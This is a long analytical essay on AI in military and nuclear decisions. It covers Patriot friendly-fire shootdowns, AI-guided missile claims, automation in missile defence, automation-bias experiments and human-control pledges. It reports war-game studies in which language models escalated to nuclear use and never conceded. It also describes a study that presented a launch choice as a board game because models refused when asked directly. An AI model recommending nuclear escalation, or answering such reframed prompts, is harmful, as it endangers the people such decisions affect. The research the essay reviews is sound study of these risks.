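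A slower response is to build more weapons. If the chance of locating each launcher rises from 95% to 99%, a state that wants five to escape needs 500 launchers instead of 100. Long and Green warned in 2015 that China would not accept decisive nuclear inferiority indefinitely and that an expensive arms race could follow. China's stockpile grew from just over 200 warheads in about 2020 to just over 600 in 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

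China's build-up fits their prediction, but that does not prove what caused it. Erickson, summarising the Pentagon's report, links the build-up to a wish to restrain American intervention in a war over Taiwan, to coerce the island and to make China a great power. Fear of a disarming strike could be among the reasons, but so could missile defence or prestige. China might have expanded its forces in much the same way even if its leaders had not considered AI.

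A country that launches on warning fires its missiles before an incoming attack hits them, so its launchers do not need to survive. China appears to be developing this option. It has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, and its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. In December 2024, it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. Silos are easy to find, so putting missiles in them makes more sense if the plan is to fire before they are hit. The risk of launching on warning is that a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

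Geist and Lohn think Russia made a similar choice. They interpret its investment in Sarmat, a large silo-based missile, as a sign that its leaders had lost confidence in mobile launchers and would try to launch during an attack. Podvig, a specialist on Russian forces, believes that Moscow's basic procedure is probably still to wait for explosions before retaliating. Sarmat is compatible with either view, because Russia could launch it during an attack, but having it doesn't mean its leaders would order that.

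Better concealment could calm these fears. Geist and Lohn suggest that a state confident it can fool an opponent's AI may trust its retaliatory force again and feel less need to launch early. But the state cannot explain its methods without helping the opponent overcome them. The opponent may still believe it can see every launcher, so deception could reassure the state without deterring an attack.

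The United States would find it difficult to reassure countries that rely on mobile launchers, because it cannot prove that it lacks a secret algorithm for finding them. Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a set distance from the launchers. Inspectors can count aircraft and missile batteries on site or in satellite images, and greater distance gives launchers more time to move, however good the software is at finding them. The obstacle is political, since many of these weapons would also defend American allies, who might object to their removal.

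## Patriot and other systems that act without a new human decision

Missile defence crews have let software fire weapons for decades, because an incoming missile can hit before people have time to decide how to respond. The US Army's Patriot system, which entered service in 1984, has a mode in which it launches interceptors unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aviators.

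### From a radar track to a launch

When a Patriot radar detects an object, software tracks it and compares its flight profile with stored criteria for different kinds of threat, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. The software also factors in whether the object answers an electronic challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF). This rule-based software is a much older kind of automation than the language models in Maven. Operators can add what they know from elsewhere, such as which friendly flights are due home.

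*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode. Crews have used automatic mode, which fully automates the kill chain, in combat since 1991.

Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, once asked a contractor's engineer where the logic for the automatic mode came from. The engineer said his company had adapted it from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace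 full of friendly aircraft.

The Army originally told units not to use Patriot's automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to take part in every step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. By his account, the Army trusted the mode too much after the war, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

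### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery, and they received no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

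The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

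The battery was also working nearly alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters by radio relay through another battery and did not have the wider air picture. The inquiry lists this as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was separated from headquarters, not that a machine controlled it.

The IFF check failed both in the aircraft and on the ground. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and the battery had never loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have disabled that mode too, so loading the codes might not have saved the aircraft, but the inquiry concluded that their absence made the accident more likely.

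US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes because they were too weak to stop a battery from firing at a friendly aircraft. The British finding is more useful because another crew that followed the same rules, with the same criteria and training, could have made the same mistake.

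### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley writes that the tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

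Central Command gave a different account. It found that two batteries and the command post had each mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the command post had then ordered the launch, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each battery's report made the others more confident. Hawley says radar interference created a false track that came from neither a missile nor the jet. In his account, the interceptor then switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found White's aircraft. This would explain how a plane could appear to fly like a ballistic missile, which Central Command's published summary does not.

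False tracks were evidently a wider problem. A press account in the AI Incident Database cites a CBS report on a journalist embedded with a Patriot battery. The battery's operators saw "spurious targets" and wondered whether the computer had generated them in error. If interference caused the track near Karbala, the agreement between two batteries was weak evidence that the track was real, because radars of the same type can have the same fault.

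According to Hawley, somebody had to bring the launchers to ready after the system detected its supposed target before it could launch. Strictly by the definition, the chain was therefore not fully automated, but nobody decided to attack. The commanders had added this human step as a safeguard, and it failed because the person who took it did not know what readying the launchers would do.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley also thought the reprimand was undeserved because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

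### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But it engaged only 11 targets, so almost one in five was friendly. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

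The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. Nine missiles in 30 days was too slow a rate to test whether people could keep up with a salvo. The board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot who thought an enemy radar had targeted him fired at a Patriot battery.

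Not all friendly fire can be blamed on automation. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. A Navy inquiry found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would mean that a pilot made the error.

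### What changed

The US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by requiring them to get its specific permission for each launch, even in self-defence. This made another shootdown less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to ask, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more interceptors, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles at them. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

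The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications, using cases like those of 2003.

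Hawley thinks the Army did not do enough. It did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators on before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews kept making errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley has a stake in this argument because he warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted what happened.

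In 2004 the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is in. American policy had required "positive human control" over such systems for about 20 years without defining it. Hawley found that officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

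### Missiles that change course

A missile that manoeuvres gives defenders less time to respond, because they have to keep revising their estimate of where it will land. That strengthens the case for automating the defence, even if the missile contains no AI.

Chinese researchers have also looked at putting AI in the missile. In 2022 a team at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed software that would let a hypersonic glide vehicle respond to interceptors during flight. Osborn's *China Seeks More "Penetrating" Hypersonic Missiles* connects the paper with a 2025 article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which credited the DF-17 missile with a "stronger defense penetrating capability". The connection is weak because the words he quotes do not mention AI and would equally fit a missile that follows turns programmed before launch, which is how much of this manoeuvring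 works. Osborn doubts that China has put the research into a working weapon and notes that the newspaper may exaggerate. The public record supports the grade "researched" for AI that evades interceptors and "fielded" for the DF-17, which the Rocket Force operates.

On 3 October 2026 North Korea fired a missile from the Wonsan area into the sea to its east. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, said the missile could change course at low altitude and that "AI was introduced into it", but did not say what the AI did, according to NDTV's *North Korea Tests AI-Enabled Ballistic Missile That Can 'Change Flight Orbit'*. She also said that crews can set the missile to at least four kinds of trajectory, depending on the purpose and the target, La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Corée du Nord annonce avoir testé un missile stratégique* (2026) reports. Choosing a setting does not require AI. State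 media, however, described the missile changing path in real time under AI guidance, according to Outlook India's *Kim Jong Un Oversees North Korea AI Missile Test* (2026).

Outsiders can check only the flight, and the measurements conflict:

| Who gives the figure | Distance flown |
|---|---|
| North Korean state media | About 1,000 km, to the target |
| South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff | More than 700 km |
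| Japan's defence ministry | About 680 km |

Kim Yo Jong claimed that South Korea loses track of missiles on this wave-like path after their first skip, which could explain why Seoul's figure is lower. Japan's measurement, reported in Báo Gia Lai's *Triều Tiên tuyên bố tích hợp AI vào tên lửa chiến lược*, counts against this explanation, but Japan and South Korea share data and may not have measured independently. Seoul says that South Korean and American defences could detect and intercept the missile. Nobody tried to intercept it, though, and Seoul has reason to reassure South Koreans, just as Pyongyang has reason to alarm them.

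In May 2026 North Korea had already announced a test of a cruise missile's AI-guided accuracy, according to Newswav's *North Korea claims it has tested AI-guided missiles and rockets*. Hong Sung-pyo of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs thinks it is too early to accept the October claims, and points out that a missile that is hard to intercept may still miss. North Korea has tested the missile, but the only evidence for the AI is its own announcement. Even if the claim is true, the software would only pick the route to the target, and someone in Pyongyang would still have chosen the target and ordered the launch.

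### Golden Dome

The United States is planning a much larger defence, Golden Dome, partly to stop hypersonic weapons. President Trump ordered the programme in January 2025, and the plans include interceptors in orbit that could destroy a missile while its motor is still burning.

The pressure to automate is greatest in boost-phase defence, where an interceptor must hit a missile while its motors are still burning. An intercontinental missile's motors burn for roughly three to five minutes. Suppose they burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and track the missile, and the nearest interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 35 seconds for a decision, about half of what the Patriot crew had in Kuwait. An officer could press a button in that time, but could hardly telephone anyone to ask whether Russia had announced a satellite launch.

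So a promise of human control over Golden Dome could mean that a person approves each interception, or only that a person switches on a mode in which software fires at whatever meets its criteria. Human control could also differ by layer, since interceptors that hit a warhead later in its flight leave many more minutes for a decision.

### Approving a shot and approving a mode

Someone who switches on an automatic mode judges in advance every track that might appear while it is on, without whatever evidence they would have about each track if they approved shots one at a time.

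| Arrangement | What a person approves | What that person does not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | One shot at one track | Whether the classification is right |
| Patriot, automatic | Every shot that meets the criteria | Which objects will meet them |
| Missile that chooses its route | A launch at a chosen target | How the missile will get there |
| Missile that searches for its target | A launch into an area | What the missile will find there |
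| Russia's Perimeter, in the automatic mode proposed in the 1980s | Retaliation if preset conditions occur | What will have caused those conditions |

Much of the judgement in an automatic mode therefore comes from the people who wrote its criteria. Those who defined an anti-radiation missile for Patriot did so before the war, without a particular country in mind. Their definition contributed more to the shooting down of the Tornado than anything the Patriot crew knew about the aircraft. An officer who turns on the mode takes responsibility for the criteria, often without having seen them.

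The length of an authorisation matters here, as it does for Perimeter's preliminary command. There were two mistaken shootdowns in 30 days, or 720 hours. If both kinds of mistake could happen only in automatic mode and the risk was the same in every hour, using the mode for one hour a day would have cut the expected number to 0.08, or about one chance in 12 of losing an aircraft. But crews would have had to use slower procedures against any missile arriving in the other 690 hours. Good intelligence about when an attack is likely improves this trade-off.

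### What a mistake costs

Suppose a battery has one chance to fire at an approaching track. If p is the probability that the track is hostile, M the harm done by leaving a real missile alone and F the harm done by shooting at something harmless, firing does less expected harm when p is greater than:

F ÷ (F + M)

If a missile would kill 18 people and a mistaken shot would kill an aircrew of two, firing saves lives on average once the chance that the track is a missile exceeds 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. A commander who counted only lives would therefore fire at some tracks that were probably friendly, which explains why air defenders lean towards shooting. The calculation holds only if the interceptor works and waiting brings no new information. In the Tornado's case, a short delay would probably have shown what the track was.

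Launching a nuclear missile requires much more certainty that an attack is real than firing an interceptor does. An interceptor can save the people underneath the incoming missile, but a retaliatory strike does not stop the warheads already on their way. If starting a nuclear war on a false alarm is 1,000 times worse than waiting through a real attack before retaliating, a launch is justified only when the chance that the attack is real exceeds 99.9%. With the hypothetical warning system described earlier, which had one false alarm in 10,000 days, an alarm in a severe crisis had a 91% chance of being real, which would be ample for firing an interceptor but far too low for a nuclear launch.

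Orbital interceptors fall somewhere between these cases. To hit a missile whose motor is still burning, they would have to strike over or near the country that launched it. Countries launch several hundred rockets into orbit each year and also test missiles, so on an ordinary day almost everything that looks like the start of an attack is not one. A mistaken shot could destroy a crewed Russian rocket, and Moscow might take the shot for the start of a real attack. Safeguard's designers could accept errors because they assumed that a nuclear war had already begun, but Golden Dome would operate in peacetime.

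## Experiments on language models and human operators

A language model that advises a leader in a crisis affects the outcome only if the leader acts on its recommendation. Researchers have mostly studied what models recommend separately from how readily people follow a machine. They have had models play war games or answer questions about crises, and have tested people on a much simpler task, telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones with a machine's advice.

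### Twenty-one games between models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the study ran five models through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. Most models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

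In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps. The other ten involved nuclear weapons, from a vague warning to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

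In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. He counts every option from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, including two that are only threats, so a few of these games may not have included a nuclear strike. After a nuclear warning, threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose a concession, even when it was losing badly.

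All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe option, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to all-out war. Under this rule, a nuclear-level choice has a 5 to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the list. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which it described as limited to military targets, and the rule turned them into an attack on cities. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his results section makes clear that it did not.

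### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring helps explain why no model backed down. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was bigger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. If Alpha fired a tactical nuclear weapon while Beta kept to artillery, Beta lost territory, and it would have lost more by offering to withdraw. The models did not receive the numerical value of each option, but they did receive the changes in territory.

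In a real crisis, a concession can end the danger for both sides. In 1962 the United States privately agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba. Payne's rules did not reward such an outcome. They also counted all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a model that launched alone could win. A real attacker would have to expect retaliation from the other side's surviving forces.

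Deadlines seem to have mattered too. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of the eight that had a deadline. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance that none came in an open-ended game would have been 3%. The median of its highest move in each game rose from deploying tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games to a level between threatening cities and preparing to strike them in games with a deadline.

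The model's behaviour evidently changed in the deadline games, but the time limit may not have been the cause, because those games also had more alarming briefings. One told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another acknowledged the taboo on nuclear weapons but said that "all options must be considered". The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Doing so would require running the same briefing with and without a time limit.

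Open-ended games may not show how a model would advise during a missile warning, which always comes with a deadline. A buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in such games would have thought it too cautious.

The briefings also gave the leaders personalities. Beta's leader was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so when Gemini called its own unpredictability a useful tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that every model played both sides and that the models behaved very differently when given the same briefing. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond a vague nuclear warning, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. The difference shows that the choice of model matters. How far the rules pushed all the models in the same direction is unclear from these games, and Payne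 had no human players to compare them with.

### Asking a model once

Later experiments include some newer models but test only single decisions, so they do not replicate Payne's tournament. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. About half were crises in which the model recommended one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Varying the countries and wording, and running every prompt five times, produced about 380,000 answers.

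In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory with no possible retaliation, and Touchent told each model that its leadership expected it to win. He presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

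Payne had found much more restraint in models a year earlier. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), he gave them diplomatic scenarios, such as a border dispute, that described the stakes as possible gains or losses.

| Experiment | Decision | Incentive to escalate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, 2026 | Up to 40 turns against another model | The more escalatory side gains territory | Tactical nuclear level reached in 95% of games |
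| Touchent | Last move of a game | Launching wins at no risk | Five of nine models launched in most runs of every version |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | No score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers, nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model |
| *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* | One choice in a diplomatic dispute | Stakes framed as gains or losses | "Escalate" chosen once in over 700 English-language decisions |

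Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference must come from other factors, such as the scoring, the briefings and an opponent that was also escalating.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the results. When its side was already winning Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a further test using the English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to write out all its analysis in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from 30 runs. Touchent suspects that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries more associations with their victims, which is plausible, but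 he could not inspect the training data. Five of the other models launched so often that the language made little difference.

Jensen and colleagues found that the models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on added pressure. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sound strategy, because countries have different doctrines; a quarter of the answers that the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

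The choice of options can also distort the answers. Two of the five options in the benchmark were nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option 40% of the time. All eight models were well below that. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of the crises, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. With a fixed list, such hedged advice is reduced to a plain threat or refusal to act.

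### From player to adviser

A game between two models shows how each responds to the other's choices when no human intervenes. A leader with a model as an adviser can ask for its reasons, request another option, call an ally or ignore it. The games therefore probably overstate how directly a model's preferences would affect events. They also miss a less visible form of influence, in which the model drafts the list of options and the leader never learns what it left out.

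Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI adviser. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of their crisis prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42%. A staff officer who asked only once wouldn't know that the next answer might differ, and one who wanted a tougher recommendation could keep asking until the model gave one. But a consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the steadiest answers in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of them.

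Judging whether models are more aggressive than people requires having both play the same game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams. The game had no nuclear options. The experts and models showed considerable overall agreement but differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies. Payne cites the experiment as evidence that models are significantly more aggressive than experts, but omits the overall agreement. The models tested are also more than two years old.

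Another result from the same experiment may hold for longer. Lamparth and colleagues told the models what the people on the simulated teams were like, and it made no significant difference, even when they described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Some American planners would like AI to predict how an opponent will react to each move. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way is poorly suited to that, although newer models might do better.

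None of this measures what a leader does with the advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises in which the leader would not otherwise have made one. If the leader follows that advice one time in ten, the model adds a threat in 2% of those crises, compared with 10% if the leader follows it half the time. Researchers can now estimate how often a model recommends a threat, at least in invented scenarios, but there appears to be no published experiment on how often people in a simulated nuclear crisis follow such advice. Jensen and colleagues listed that kind of study as future work in August 2026.

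Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give experienced officials the same crisis scenario with advice from a model, the same advice from a human, or no advice, and compare their choices. Some of the advice would have to be bad, because agreement with good advice is weak evidence of over-reliance.

### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides the best evidence on how people use a machine's advice in a military task. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults across the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

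Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right about half the time. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

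Over-reliance on AI followed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Participants with some exposure to AI relied on it too much, and those with the most exposure did so less. The result for the most experienced group is weak evidence about real experts, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

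*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched an estimated 8% of their answers to match it, while the civilians switched 18%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and performance during practice.

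The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to rely on a machine's advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the unadjusted count includes only 20 cases of a cadet following bad advice. The civilians also answered in 2022, before chatbots became common, although Kahn and colleagues argue that this makes little difference to recognising aircraft.

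Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, the cadets in 44% of trials and the civilians in 45%. These figures are probably too high. They describe an analysis of advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that they counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four rounds in nine had AI advice, there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice, and they report 516 trials. If so, some of the apparent rejections were people who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it.

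Ignoring a machine can still be as deadly as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### How far a survey can go

The cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey and earned a small bonus in their course. No one would die if they were wrong, and no superior was waiting for an answer. People who approve strikes are usually older than the cadets and have habits formed over years of using particular systems. Other research on military personnel has mostly asked what they think of AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its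 proper use. Officers' answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how they would act with only seconds to decide.

Two features of the task could make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in real use. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, so they had a position to defend, whereas Maven's users may first see a target with the software's label already on it. The advice was also wrong half the time, while a working military system would be right far more often. Patriot's crews, for example, had learned to trust a system that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

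The experiment also covered only one kind of mistake, following bad advice. It did not measure how often people overlook a danger because the machine has raised no alarm, which is the more likely mistake for someone watching a screen all night.

### Remedies

Training is the best-supported remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and combat decisions, and they made fewer mistakes, but the academy also selects its cadets, so the training may not be the reason. A fair test would randomly assign half of a group of officers to the training and compare them with the other half some months later. If the pattern from the nine-country survey holds, a short introductory course could even make things worse, because people might learn enough to trust a system but not enough to question it.

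The survey partly tested the effect of displaying uncertainty by describing the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, against 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians responded almost identically to the two descriptions. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. The result therefore shows that cadets pay attention to a label, although Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign that they respond sensibly to evidence of reliability. If a contractor's label overstates a system's reliability, cadets will accept more wrong advice. The survey did not test the different remedy of attaching a warning to a single recommendation, for instance that the software is only 60%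 sure of its identification of an aircraft.

The label influenced the cadets more than whether the adviser was a machine, and they changed their answers at nearly the same rate for the AI as for the human analyst. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept confident advice, which would also affect a headquarters without AI.

Research outside the armed forces supports checking a recommendation against an independent source. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users question and verify a system's output. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Decision-support systems that present their reasoning in a fluent paragraph may carry this risk. In the aircraft task, participants could check the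 picture but had no second sensor or adviser, so the results do not show what officers do when two sources disagree.

A remedy can also make people reject too much good advice. Suppose an officer working alone identifies 77 of 100 aircraft correctly, as the cadets did in practice, and a machine identifies 95. An officer who always ignores the machine makes 23 mistakes, and one who always follows it makes five. Ignoring the advice was the better policy in the experiment, where it was right half the time. The stubbornness that earns a good score in the survey would lead to more mistakes with a good system. Researchers therefore have to test a remedy at the real system's accuracy and count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

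Both aircraft experiments gave people very little time, but neither made anyone wait before confirming a decision. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, but only by allowing time for new radar data to arrive. Without new data, the wait may make an officer more confident in the recommendation already on the screen. A trial could separate the two effects by making every participant wait and giving only half of them new data.

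## Commitments to human control and the dispute over what they require

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only that decision, while others also cover the warnings and options that lead up to it. None is binding under international law. In 2026 governments argued about how far such promises should go, and the Pentagon had a similar argument with one of its software suppliers.

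### The decision and what informs it

The United States made the first of these promises in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, had suggested it in mid-2021. That same year, a national commission on AI recommended restricting AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, McGuire recalls that Pentagon staff found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let a machine decide. He thinks the promise got into the review mainly because they had more pressing things to argue about.

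In the review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this promise broad, because satellite operators, intelligence analysts and war planners all inform the president. Britain and France adopted similar wording later that year.

American officials then spent about two years seeking a matching statement from China. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats this wording. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement between Biden and Xi, but he considers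 it a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. The sentence covers only the decision, not whatever informs or executes it.

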